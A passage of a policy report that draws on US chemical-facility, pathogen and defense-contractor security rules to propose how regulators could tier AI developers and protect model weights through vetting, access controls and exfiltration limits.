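DHS supplied attack scenarios for this exercise. Chemical Facility Security News (2008), a specialist blog, listed eight: an attack from the water, a vehicle bomb, an assault team, an attack from a distance, an aircraft, theft, diversion and sabotage. The first five applied to release chemicals. The distributor would have studied how someone might break in and take cylinders (theft) or pose as a customer to obtain them (diversion). A facility could also write its own variation, but the blog advised against this unless someone trained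 in attack scenarios was available.

DHS used these scenarios, which resemble a design basis threat, to evaluate security and compare risks across the industry. But CISA's *Risk-Based Performance Standards Guidance* (2009) states that they "are not 'Design Basis' threats" and that no facility had to be able to defend itself against each of them. The adversary baseline therefore listed methods of attack but did not require facilities to defeat an attacker of a stated strength. This was probably realistic, since a small distributor cannot maintain a guard force able to fight off an assault team. However, it meant that DHS's approval of a facility did not show which attackers the facility could stop.

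An AI regulator could supply scenarios too, such as an employee copying the weights, an intruder entering through a supplier's software, or a thief removing hardware from a data center. Each developer would trace these attacks through its own systems and might find weaknesses that a general checklist misses. But the intruder entering through a supplier's software could be a lone professional at OC2 on RAND's scale or a foreign intelligence service at OC4, and a developer would be tempted to analyze the one it can stop. The regulator would therefore need to specify the attacker level for each scenario.

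### Plans, inspections and orders

The distributor then had 120 days from notice to submit a site security plan. The plan had to address every weakness identified in the assessment and show how the company would meet 18 performance standards, which covered areas including perimeters, access, cybersecurity, training and record-keeping. DHS expected more of facilities in higher tiers, but let the company choose its measures. Congress barred DHS from rejecting a plan because it included or lacked a particular measure. Officials had to show that the plan as a whole failed a standard.

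The 2009 guidance suggested measures without requiring them. For chemicals at risk of theft, it proposed locked racks, inventory tracking, checks on customers, and a rule that nobody be alone with the stock. It also recommended background checks on employees who never handle the chemicals but can arrange their sale or shipment. AI developers have employees in the same position, such as an administrator who never works on a model but can grant someone else access to it.

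CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Process* describes two stages of approval. CISA first reviewed the plan on paper and, if satisfied, sent a letter of authorization. An inspector then visited to confirm that the plan was accurate and the measures were adequate before CISA sent a letter of approval. The facility audited itself every year, and CISA aimed to inspect it every two years, normally with 24 hours' notice. Unlike DOE's system for weapons sites, the regulation did not provide for government teams to stage mock attacks.

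When a facility broke the rules, DHS usually ordered the operator to fix the problem before imposing any penalty. If the facility violated the order, DHS could fine it up to $41,093 a day, shut it down, or both. The operator could contest the decision before a neutral official. Giving operators a chance to fix problems first may have encouraged honesty. Industry representatives told GAO that they could discuss possible vulnerabilities candidly with their CISA contacts, without fear of punishment. GAO interviewed only six companies, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council, so other companies may have had a different experience.

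### How well the sorting worked

GAO found in April 2013 that DHS had based the first tiers mainly on possible deaths and injuries, leaving out economic damage and differences in the sites' vulnerability. By then, companies had spent years planning security to match those tiers. DHS began a thorough review in 2013, with a panel of outside experts and a check by Sandia National Laboratories, and introduced the three-part method in 2016.

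DHS was also slow to review plans. In 2013, GAO estimated that DHS would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,100 plans in its backlog. The following year, Congress created a faster route for facilities in Tiers 3 and 4. They could submit a plan that CISA would accept unless it was deficient on its face, then move straight to regular compliance inspections. Our distributor could have used this route, and its plan would then have taken effect before any inspector visited. GAO later credited DHS with greatly reducing the backlog.

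The CFATS cybersecurity guidance became outdated. GAO reported in 2020 that DHS had not revised it in more than ten years, and CISA's cover sheet for the document still gives the date May 2009. CISA was planning a rule to strengthen physical security and cybersecurity when the program ended, according to Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress*. A chemical plant can tolerate outdated cybersecurity guidance for a while because its fences and locks still work. Guidance from 2009 would be almost useless to an AI developer, whose main asset is a file.

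Some evidence suggests that the program improved security, but it is hard to check. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* cites a DHS claim that facilities increased their security measures by almost 60 percent under CFATS. This figure counts measures and does not show how many attacks they would have stopped. Inspectors found faults, including unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks. They made about 160 visits a month before the program ended, according to Quartz, enough to reach all 3,200 high-risk facilities in 20 months. GAO wanted to analyze the inspection and enforcement data for its 2026 study, but CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form.

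### Checking names against the terrorist watchlist

One performance standard required facilities to identify people with terrorist ties among the staff and unescorted visitors who could reach restricted areas. An employer could verify identity and criminal history, but the government does not let companies search its terrorist watchlist. DHS published this requirement in 2007 and took until December 2015 to start the Personnel Surety Program, which gave facilities a way to meet it. The program began with the riskiest sites and reached the rest from July 2019. GAO lists four options:

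1. The facility sent names and dates of birth, or similar details, directly to CISA, which checked them.
2. The facility relied on checks by other DHS programs, such as the one for truck drivers who carry hazardous materials.
3. The facility electronically verified a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, a federal card that uses biometrics such as fingerprints.
4. Someone at the facility looked at a badge from any federal program that periodically checks its holders for terrorist ties.

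CISA acknowledged that the last option was weaker, because a person looking at a badge may not notice that it is expired, revoked or forged.

CISA officials told GAO that the program was continuously vetting about 500,000 people when it ended. It cost CISA about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person. In its letter responding to GAO, DHS instead gave about 500,000 as the number of people CISA had vetted through the program, and added that 13 of them were on the watchlist.

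By DHS's figures, the program found about one match for every 38,000 people. CISA had been checking an average of 9,000 names a month, according to Dark Reading, so it could expect a match about every four months. About four months after the checks stopped, Kelly Murray, who led chemical security at CISA, similarly estimated that they would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist in that time. A match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, but the count also leaves out anyone who stayed away because they expected a check. At this price, the program need not have stopped many attacks to be worthwhile.

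The terrorist watchlist would be the wrong list for screening an AI developer's staff, because an intelligence service that wanted model weights could recruit an engineer with no terrorist ties. Even the FBI's broader risk assessments for people who handle dangerous pathogens look for legal disqualifiers that such a recruit may not have. But the division of work under CFATS would also suit AI developers. The developer knows who has access and the government holds the intelligence files, so the developer could submit names and the government could check them without sharing the files. CFATS also let a person whom DHS labeled a potential threat challenge the finding before a neutral official. AI researchers would have good reason to want that right, since many of them work outside their home countries.

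### The end of the program

Congress had to renew the law that authorized CFATS. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 for H.R. 4470, a bill to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked quick passage in the Senate. According to the trade news site 3E, he argued that the program placed an undue burden on smaller companies and, citing a 2021 GAO audit, that it was inefficient and redundant. Quartz reported that he was willing to vote for the extension if the Senate also adopted his plan to score proposed programs for duplication. The program's authority expired on July 28.

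Many of the companies regulated under CFATS wanted the rules reinstated. Eric Byer of the Alliance for Chemical Distribution told 3E that 98 percent of its members were small businesses, and that they valued having someone at CFATS to contact about security and watchlist checks. Industries rarely lobby for their own inspectors, which suggests that the companies found the government's services useful. Those that have already paid for fences and alarms may also be happy for their competitors to face the same requirement.

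CISA canceled its upcoming inspections and moved roughly 100 inspectors to a voluntary program, as Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported. It also stopped checking names. Within months, around 41,000 people it would otherwise have vetted had gone unchecked, according to HSToday.

Congress had not revived the program by late summer 2026. Its rules were still in the Code of Federal Regulations that August, but DHS wrote to GAO on August 24 that it no longer had the authority to enforce them. High-risk facilities now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA has not assessed how their security has changed since, so the end of CFATS has produced almost no evidence of what companies do without a mandate.

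The voluntary program, ChemLock, offers free advice, training and site assessments. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) criticized the administration's January plan to eliminate it. The program survived, but with far fewer services. GAO found that the number of active CISA staff supporting chemical security fell from 214 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 52 a year later, and that CISA had stopped most on-site assessments. Companies no longer knew whom to call. Representatives of one company said that when an illegal campfire spread to its perimeter fence, their CISA contact had brought together the police, the fire department, social services and the railroad that owned the neighboring land, which they would not have known how to do themselves.

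CISA officials and the industry representatives GAO interviewed agreed that the loss of watchlist checks was the biggest security problem since the program ended. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to vet people voluntarily, and seek new legal authority if necessary. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns, and asked GAO to consider the recommendation "closed as implemented" because CISA still offered other help. GAO kept the recommendation. The privacy concern is serious, since a voluntary program would collect sensitive personal details without the rules and appeal rights that came with CFATS, but companies cannot run these checks themselves.

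CFATS shows the risk of putting an expiration date on AI security rules, which lawmakers might want because the technology changes so fast that any rule will need revision. Reporting, inspections and vetting under CFATS all depended on the same authority, and all stopped when one senator objected to a bill to extend it that the House had passed almost unanimously. A law could instead require Congress or the regulator to review the rules every two years while the existing duties stay in force. It could also give the vetting service its own permanent authority, so that a dispute about inspections doesn't end background checks.

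### What should sort AI developers into tiers

Chlorine, like plutonium, is easy to grade because anyone with a scale can measure it, and CISA could use known physical properties to estimate how far a cloud would travel. The regulation's official text shows no amendment to the list of chemicals since November 2007. An AI regulator would need a measure that is similarly easy to check and that tracks the harm a stolen model could do. The two main candidates are training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and tested capability (what tests show the model can do).

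Compute is the closer equivalent of pounds of chlorine. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check its report against chip purchase records, electricity bills and cloud invoices. CFATS covered facilities that planned to possess a listed chemical as well as those that already did. A compute threshold could likewise apply before there are finished weights to steal. The SAFE-AI proposal uses compute tiers.

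A compute threshold becomes outdated quickly. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, the pace Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited, and a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations to train. Tier 3 and 4 facilities had to file a new Top-Screen every three years. After three years, an equally capable model would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of a 10²⁶ threshold.

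A fixed threshold would also cover too many harmless models. As chips got cheaper, more companies would train models above 10²⁶, including some no more dangerous than those anyone could download. No single threshold could cover small dangerous models and also exempt large harmless ones.

How officials count compute also matters. The CFATS threshold for propane is 60,000 pounds, as Government Technology explains, but facilities may ignore tanks of 10,000 pounds or less. A site with seven 10,000-pound tanks could therefore hold 70,000 pounds without having to report any. For certain chemical weapons agents, the rule instead counts all such agents on the site toward a combined threshold of 100 grams. An AI rule should likewise add up compute across training runs, because a developer could otherwise split training into several runs that each fall below the threshold. Officials would also have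 to decide how to count a small model trained on a larger model's answers, since its training may have used little compute.

Tested capability is a more direct measure of danger. A threshold such as "gives substantial help to someone trying to build a biological weapon" would keep its meaning however much compute the model took to train. But the tests behind it would need to be replaced with harder ones once most models got nearly every question right, because they would no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. A model's results can also go out of date, because further training or better tools can give it abilities it lacked when tested.

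Testing has other weaknesses as a trigger for security. Testers can examine only a model that already exists, so a thief could take the weights before the tests are finished. Independent testers, whom DOE-style grading would also need, may still fail to draw out dangerous abilities. AI also has no equivalent of CISA's models of gas and blast, so estimating likely deaths from a score on a biology test requires a lot of guesswork.

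The best solution is probably to use both measures in the order CFATS used them, with compute determining who has to report and capability then determining the tier. An error in the compute threshold does less damage if crossing it triggers only a report, because a threshold that is too low just makes some harmless developers fill out a form. Officials could therefore set it low and revise it every year. A low threshold would still miss some small, efficient models, so officials would also need the power DHS had under CFATS to demand information from any facility and rank it as high-risk based on any available evidence.

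Under CFATS, DHS could assign a facility a preliminary tier from its Top-Screen and change it after seeing the vulnerability assessment. A regulator could likewise provisionally place a developer planning a very large training run in the top tier before testing, and move it down only if independent tests supported a lower tier. A developer that refused testing would stay in the top tier, much as a chemical company that would not report was presumed to be high-risk. Developers would have a reason to cooperate, since a good result would save them money.

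CFATS applied to whoever possessed the chemical, and an AI rule should likewise apply to whoever possesses the model's weights. Developers often run their models in other companies' data centers, so a rule that covered only the company that trained the model might leave out a cloud provider with a copy of the weights.

The CFATS timetable, however, would be far too slow for AI developers. A company could take 60 days to report, then 90 for the vulnerability assessment and another 120 for the security plan, a total of 270 days even if DHS responded instantly each time. By then, a developer might have replaced the model. The regulator would have to approve the plan before training finished, which is feasible if it has a handful of plans to review instead of 3,000.

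Because there are so few frontier developers, the government could also skip the formula and name the companies that need the strongest protection. That would work about as well for now and would avoid arguments over how to count compute. It would work less well as training costs fell and companies unknown to officials became able to build equally dangerous models.

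## Dangerous pathogens: Tier 1 select agent rules and vetting by the FBI

Stealing a pathogen is more like copying a file than like stealing chlorine, because a thief can take a trace of anthrax bacteria, grow as much as he wants, and leave the original flask looking untouched. Counting vials cannot rule out such a theft, so US laboratory rules depend heavily on vetting the people with access. The FBI checks each person against government records, and for the most dangerous organisms, the employer must also judge that person's conduct.

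The rules grew out of the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. That year's USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime for certain categories of people to possess listed pathogens. In June 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act required laboratories to register with the government if they held any of the listed organisms and poisons, which the law calls "select agents and toxins."

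Two agencies run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) covers threats to people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service covers threats to animals and plants. They share responsibility for agents such as anthrax that threaten people and livestock. The regulations are in three largely parallel parts of the federal code: 42 CFR Part 73 for human health, 9 CFR Part 121 for animals and 7 CFR Part 331 for plants.

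The U.S. Code calls for security measures to prevent access to select agents "for use in domestic or international terrorism or for any other criminal purpose." It doesn't specify how many attackers a laboratory should expect or what they can do. Each laboratory assesses the risks at its own site and writes a security plan based on that assessment.

### Registering the laboratory

A laboratory applies to one of the two agencies, listing the agents it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the agency issues a certificate, which the laboratory must typically renew at least every three years. In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered entities. Universities made up 36 percent, state and local government laboratories 29 percent, and companies 17 percent. The rest were federal laboratories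 and private nonprofits.

Each entity must name a responsible official. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017), this person must pass the FBI check, have authority to act for the institution, and be physically present there, not just reachable by phone or video. The official must also make sure every registered room is inspected each year.

Government inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, some unannounced. When they find serious violations, the program can agree on a corrective plan with the laboratory, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who can seek fines. That year, one entity started a corrective plan, and the program referred one for possible penalties but suspended or revoked no registrations. The program takes the small number of cases as a sign that most laboratories comply, though lenient inspectors would produce the same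 figures.

Getting in can be slow. Of the seven new registrations that the program approved in 2024, one application dated from 2019.

### What the FBI checks

For the security risk assessment, a new applicant for access sends the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group a form, a photograph and two fingerprint cards. The group's staff then search electronic records for legal disqualifiers. Approval lasts three years.

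The criminal code bars anyone convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison from possessing select agents. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people with a dishonorable military discharge, members of terrorist organizations, and people formally judged mentally incompetent or committed to a psychiatric institution. Many of these categories also disqualify people from buying guns.

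Foreign nationals can get access. The law excludes those in the country unlawfully. It also excludes citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. China and Russia are not on that list, so a Chinese researcher with a valid visa faces much the same check as an American.

The 2002 act also gives officials discretion to deny or limit access if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the applicant of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power. The last of these would matter most to an AI developer worried about espionage.

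At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, counting renewals and people who work at more than one site, and the FBI identified 18 applicants as legally barred. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had a formal finding about mental illness. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded. None of the 18 was barred as a terrorist or foreign agent. The check may have deterred some such people from applying, but the applicants it stops are mostly those whom an ordinary criminal and immigration check would stop.

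### The insider with a clean record

Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, would probably have passed the FBI's vetting. He had worked there for more than 20 years and kept a flask of spores that investigators genetically linked to the 2001 anthrax letters. He helped the FBI examine the evidence early in the case, and in 2003 he received one of the Army's top civilian awards for his work on anthrax vaccine. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him.

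The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone, but no court tested that conclusion. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from.

If the government was right, the attacker was a vetted expert using a laboratory he was entitled to use. Investigators pointed to the unusual late-night hours he spent in the laboratory, often alone, in the weeks before the mailings. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later studied his medical records and found a long history of disturbing behavior. They concluded that this history should have kept him out of such work and that the Army could have discovered it by looking. A search for convictions would not have revealed either the late hours or the history of disturbing behavior.

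In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, advised against a national reliability program for everyone with access to select agents, modeled on the military's program for people who handle nuclear weapons. The board found too little evidence that such programs catch dangerous insiders to justify the burden on laboratories, and it feared that intrusive monitoring would drive good scientists away. It preferred to strengthen local management and encourage colleagues to speak up.

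A simple calculation supports the board's doubts about prediction. Suppose one of the 8,902 people with approval is planning a theft, and a psychological screen catches 90 percent of such people but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The screen would flag about 178 innocent people and still have a one in ten chance of missing the thief. Removing everyone flagged would cause a laboratory to lose far more in expertise than it gained in security, while ignoring most of the flags would leave the risk of theft about the same as before.

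The Ivins case, however, depends less on prediction. According to the specialists, the warning signs had already appeared, and nobody with power over his access had collected them. Screening thousands of people for a hidden tendency is much harder than making sure a colleague's worry reaches someone who can act on it.

### Tier 1

President Obama signed Executive Order 13546 in July 2010. Its text, reproduced by the trade website CustomsMobile, mentions concern that inconsistent security practices and inspections across agencies could make compliance costly and complex enough to discourage legitimate research. The order required officials to designate the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse as Tier 1, in order to focus the strictest measures on those agents instead of imposing them on every laboratory. CDC (2012) introduced the tiers in a final rule in October 2012.

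Tier 1 includes anthrax, plague, smallpox, the Ebola and Marburg viruses, botulinum toxin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. At the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered entities, or 52 percent, held at least one Tier 1 registration, a far larger share than CFATS ranked as high-risk.

The eCFR's *Security*, the animal-health version of the rules, requires at least three physical barriers around Tier 1 material, each of which must further delay an intruder. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* gives examples, such as a card reader on the building, another on the room and a biometric lock on the freezer. A camera doesn't count as a barrier, because it can't stop anyone. The room must also have an intrusion alarm unless someone is inside.

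Guards or police must be able to reach the first barrier within 15 minutes of an alarm. If they can't, the barriers must be strong enough to hold intruders until they arrive. The program took the 15-minute target from Defense Department standards for protecting high-consequence assets. Its guidance warns that local police who are used to false alarms may treat one from a laboratory as routine, and it encourages laboratories to explain to them beforehand what a thief might take. (Foot-and-mouth and rinderpest, which are diseases of livestock, need a fourth barrier and armed guards on site who can respond within five minutes.)

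These rules require a laboratory to have three barriers that delay an intruder, but they do not specify whether that intruder is a burglar with a crowbar or a trained team with explosives.

Tier 1 rules also require employers to assess each person's suitability before granting access and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Staff must report any incident or condition, their own or a colleague's, that could affect that person's ability to work safely or protect the agents. The guidance recommends making peer reports anonymous and protecting whistleblowers from reprisals. For continuing monitoring, it suggests annual performance reviews, reviews of who has access, and new criminal record checks, but leaves the choice to the employer.

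The government therefore checks records, while the employer judges conduct. The FBI can find an indictment in another state that a laboratory manager would probably miss, but the manager is better placed to notice that a colleague has become erratic and started coming in at midnight. Employers have reasons to be lenient, however. A university whose grants depend on a famous scientist may dismiss his behavior as eccentric, and the Army gave Ivins an award while he worked for it.

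### Vetted people can still ship live anthrax

In May 2015, a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent as dead. Dugway had used radiation to kill the spores, then tested too little of each batch to be sure the radiation had worked. It had been sending such samples for about a decade. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but a Defense Department review that July counted 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries that had received live spores, and the number later grew.

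Vetting does not prevent this kind of failure. Dugway's staff and everyone who handled the packages apparently believed the samples were harmless. Once Dugway had declared the spores dead, the security rules for live anthrax no longer applied to them. The 2017 regulations closed part of this gap by requiring laboratories to validate their methods of killing an agent before treating it as exempt. The responsible official must also investigate when a validated method fails.

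Laboratories reported no thefts to the program in 2024. Of the nine losses they reported, eight resulted from record-keeping problems, and in the ninth a laboratory recovered the missing material. The program reported 14 security matters to the FBI, including a trespasser, a suspected phishing email and select agents found outside registered rooms. The absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that nobody stole anything, because a scientist who grew a private culture from a trace of an agent would not have caused a discrepancy in the inventory.

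### What the rules cost research

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported early predictions that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement in the first year. Far fewer are registered now. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities withdrew. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but that doesn't show whether the rules had made the work less attractive.

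To see whether the rules had harmed research, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2002 act. Their 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control. After 2002, the numbers of papers and authors rose, and more institutions worked together. However, scientists moved in and out of the field faster than in *Klebsiella* research, and each million dollars of federal funding produced far fewer papers. By that measure, the cost of research rose two- to fivefold.

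The regulations probably don't explain the whole increase. Congress sharply increased biodefense funding after 2001, and new laboratories spend heavily on buildings and equipment before they publish anything. The study also could not count scientists who chose another subject, because they never appeared in the data. *Historical Case Studies for Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, 2024) notes that no general framework exists for estimating how much research is forgone because of biosecurity policies. The evidence suggests that research continued under the rules, though they may have made it considerably more expensive.

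### The list changes slowly, the security rules more slowly

The law requires officials to review the list of agents every two years. Existing duties stay in force in the meantime, unlike those under CFATS. The reviews run late. The latest began in 2020 and produced final rules in December 2024.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced that five agents would be removed from the list on January 16, 2025, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect animals. These three were the agents laboratories most often registered with CDC. They accounted for 240 of the 1,391 identifications in diagnostic and similar samples reported to CDC in 2024, so removing them should cut much paperwork. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the final rule for human health, dealt only with the list and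 left the other changes CDC had proposed in January 2024 to a separate action.

The animal-health security rules in force in August 2026 had not changed since September 2018. The Federal Select Agent Program kept inspecting in 2025, a year when funding for both departments lapsed. Its summary for that year, published in June 2026, lists 164 final inspection reports, 88 percent of them issued within the target of 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

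An AI regulator that borrowed this system would need power to add or remove a model by order within days, with public comment afterwards.

### Registering the holders of model weights

The select agent program suits model weights better than the chemical or nuclear rules in one respect, because it covers material that a thief can multiply. A version for AI would start with a list of models, chosen by tiering like that discussed for CFATS. Every organization with a usable copy of a listed model's weights, including cloud providers and outside testers, would have to register.

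Laboratories need approval before they send a select agent to another site, and the recipient must be registered. The program approved 231 such transfers in 2024. A similar rule for model weights should cover copies sent to another organization or a new data center, but not copies between machines in the same protected system. Developers load weights onto new servers all the time, and no regulator could approve each copy.

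The harder problem is deciding which employees have access. In a laboratory, access mostly means being able to enter a room and open a freezer. At an AI developer, an engineer may work with a model every day without being able to copy it, while someone who never uses the model could take it. The federal definition of access to pathogens helps because it covers anyone who possesses an agent or has the ability to gain possession of it.

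Three invented employees illustrate who has access to a model's weights. A researcher who sends training jobs through an internal tool and gets back test scores does not have access if the tool really prevents her from exporting the weights. An infrastructure engineer who maintains the software on the servers that run the model does have access. His account can't open the stored file, but his code runs next to the decrypted weights, and a few extra lines could write them to another machine. An administrator who manages staff accounts and has no interest in AI models also has access, because she can give herself the engineer's permissions.

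At a developer with loose controls, this definition might cover most of the technical staff. That would be expensive, which would give the company a reason to redesign its systems so that fewer people could reach the weights. It could, for instance, require a second person to approve any change to the code on those servers or any new permission.

The pathogen rules let cleaners and repair workers without FBI approval enter if an approved person escorts them continuously. An AI developer could similarly let an unvetted engineer work on sensitive servers if a vetted colleague approved every change before it took effect. But reviewing code is harder than escorting a cleaner, and a skilled programmer can hide a harmful function in an innocent-looking change, so the exception would have to be narrow.

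The rules also need to cover software agents that write and run code on their own. An agent working under an engineer's account can reach whatever that account can reach, but it can't be fingerprinted for a background check. The simplest solution is to treat anyone who can instruct the agent as having all of its access. A company would then be in violation if it let hundreds of unvetted employees direct an agent with permission to read the weights, no matter who typed the command.

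### Carrying over the Tier 1 measures

The three barriers could be adapted into three separate controls on a model's weights, such as isolated storage, encryption keys that no one person can use, and a physical limit on outgoing data. If one administrator can switch off all three, they amount to a single barrier.

The 15-minute rule also has a useful equivalent for model weights. If the weights come to two terabytes, a thief with a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy more than half of them in 15 minutes. If transfers were capped at one megabyte per second, the thief could copy less than 0.05 percent in that time. The regulator could let developers choose between responding quickly and limiting how fast data can leave, as the pathogen rules do with response and delay, as long as the two together stopped the theft.

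Laboratories must audit their stored agents when a lead scientist joins or leaves. Similarly, when a senior engineer leaves, an AI developer should cancel the engineer's credentials and then look for copies of the weights outside approved storage. Given what happened at Dugway, the developer should also have someone independent test any copy it considers harmless because the copy is encrypted, incomplete or deliberately weakened. The tester should try to recover a working model before the security rules stop applying to that copy.

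Peer reporting could be misused at AI companies, where employees disagree strongly about the risks of the technology and some of them go public. A manager could use a suitability program to label a critic unreliable and take away her access. The rules should limit reports to conduct that bears on security, such as attempts to get around controls or unexplained contact with a foreign government. They should also let employees appeal to someone outside their chain of command.

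### What Congress would have to pass

A developer can already run its own suitability program, but it can't order the FBI to check its staff. Congress would need to authorize the checks, specify who must undergo them, create a duty to register, and set penalties. Under current law, possessing a select agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so the duty falls on the people who hold the agent as well as on their institution.

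Copying the list of disqualifiers word for word would be a mistake. Federal law still treats marijuana as a controlled substance, so a rule against unlawful drug users would exclude engineers in California who use it legally under state law and do little to stop foreign spies. Convictions for serious fraud or computer crime are more relevant. Suspicion of acting for a foreign power should become a central criterion.

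A statute would also give developers legal protection. Federal law restricts discrimination by citizenship or national origin, but allows employers to apply citizenship requirements that another law imposes. A company that decides on its own to keep Chinese engineers away from the weights risks a lawsuit and may exclude many loyal people. Both risks are lower if it applies the same government check to everyone with access.

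Congress should also limit what needs approval in advance. In 2024 the select agent program approved 960 registration changes that required its review, and 551 of them modified the planned work or its supporting documents. AI researchers change their plans weekly. A regulator needs to know where the weights are and who can access them, but it can let developers choose their own experiments unless an experiment would change either of those.

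### Three ways to vet AI staff

Mitch and colleagues propose three ways for the federal government to help AI developers vet people in sensitive jobs. All three are proposed as voluntary partnerships, but a law could make any of them compulsory. The first two would rely on the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates people for security clearances.

| Option | What the government does | What the developer receives | Can foreign nationals take part? |
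|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | DCSA runs a full background investigation, then monitors criminal, financial and terrorism records | A decision on eligibility | No, US citizens only |
| Tailored investigation | DCSA runs selected parts of the process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence | Findings about risk, with the decision left to the developer | Possibly |
| Database screening | An agency such as Homeland Security or Justice searches security databases | Pass or fail for each category of concern | Yes, if the law follows the select agent model |

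The strongest objection to clearances is that they require citizenship. AI companies recruit many of their best researchers abroad, and Mitch and colleagues warn that requiring clearances could shut these researchers out and slow progress. The other two options could avoid this. Nearly 9,000 people hold select agent approvals under a system that does not require citizenship, so the government can vet foreign nationals for dangerous work without banning them as a group. But it has less to check when someone has spent most of their life in a country that won't share its records.

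Delay is mainly a problem for the first two. DCSA has a substantial backlog, although Mitch and colleagues cite a May 2025 report that it had fallen by 24 percent. Database screening would add much less work. If five developers each gave 500 people access, they would submit 2,500 names, fewer than the 4,210 approvals the select agent program granted in 2024. A tailored investigation might be quicker than a clearance, but DCSA would first need new legal authority and procedures.

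All three would collect sensitive personal information, and deeper inquiries would intrude more on privacy. The select agent program at least puts its disqualifiers in law and allows appeals. Appeals work well when the dispute is about a conviction. If an intelligence agency suspects someone of working for a foreign government, the evidence is probably secret, and an employee who cannot see it will struggle to rebut it. AI staff would need an independent reviewer with a security clearance to examine the file on their behalf. State employment law is a smaller problem. California forbids employers to ask about criminal history on an initial job application, but a developer could comply by running the check after making an offer.

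False positives are a greater danger with database screening, because records can be incomplete or out of date and a bare "fail" gives the developer nothing to weigh. A tailored investigation returns findings that people can discuss, but it also leaves the decision to a company that may badly want to keep the engineer. Mitch and colleagues add that vetting for terrorism and espionage may miss people who are careless or in need of money. The full clearance process does look at finances, but with the other methods the employer would have to monitor for these problems itself.

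A pass-or-fail answer has another drawback, which matters more for espionage than for terrorism. Someone who fails learns that the government suspects him, and so does any intelligence service that recruited him. Counterintelligence officers might therefore prefer to let him pass and watch him, which would put the developer at risk. The law should require them to tell a senior security officer at the company when they do this, so that the company can quietly keep him away from the weights.

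Developers can use different methods for different employees. Database screening is cheap enough to cover everyone with access, with the employer judging their conduct from then on. The tailored investigation makes more sense for the few who can export the weights or turn off the controls that protect them. Clearances instead let people see government secrets, some of which a developer's security team may need to understand who is attacking the developer.

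## Defense contractors: facility clearances and classified work

The pathogen rules focus on vetting people. The National Industrial Security Program protects classified information that the US government shares with private companies or pays them to produce. Officials vet the company as well as its people, looking at where it is incorporated, who runs it and which foreign interests could influence it.

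President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in January 1993 with Executive Order 12829, which replaced separate agency programs. The current rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, published in the eCFR as the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Five agencies can enforce them: the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the NRC, and the Director of National Intelligence. DCSA, the Defense Department agency that investigates people for clearances, covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

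### One company's path to a clearance

If the Navy wants to try a company's sonar-analysis software on recordings classified as Secret, the company needs a facility clearance. The company can't apply for one itself. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a sponsor, either a government customer or a contractor that already has a clearance. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified information.

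DCSA checks that the company exists under US law, is located in the United States or its territories, and has a record of honest dealing. The company must also fill three posts. The senior management official is accountable for the whole facility and may not delegate that accountability. The facility security officer runs day-to-day security, and a third official runs a program to detect insider threats. One person can hold more than one post. With rare exceptions, these officials must be US citizens, and each needs a personal clearance at the same level as the company's.

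DCSA can also require clearances for other people with power over the company, such as a majority shareholder, or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board adopts a resolution stating that the person will have no access to classified information and is not in a position to harm the company's classified work.

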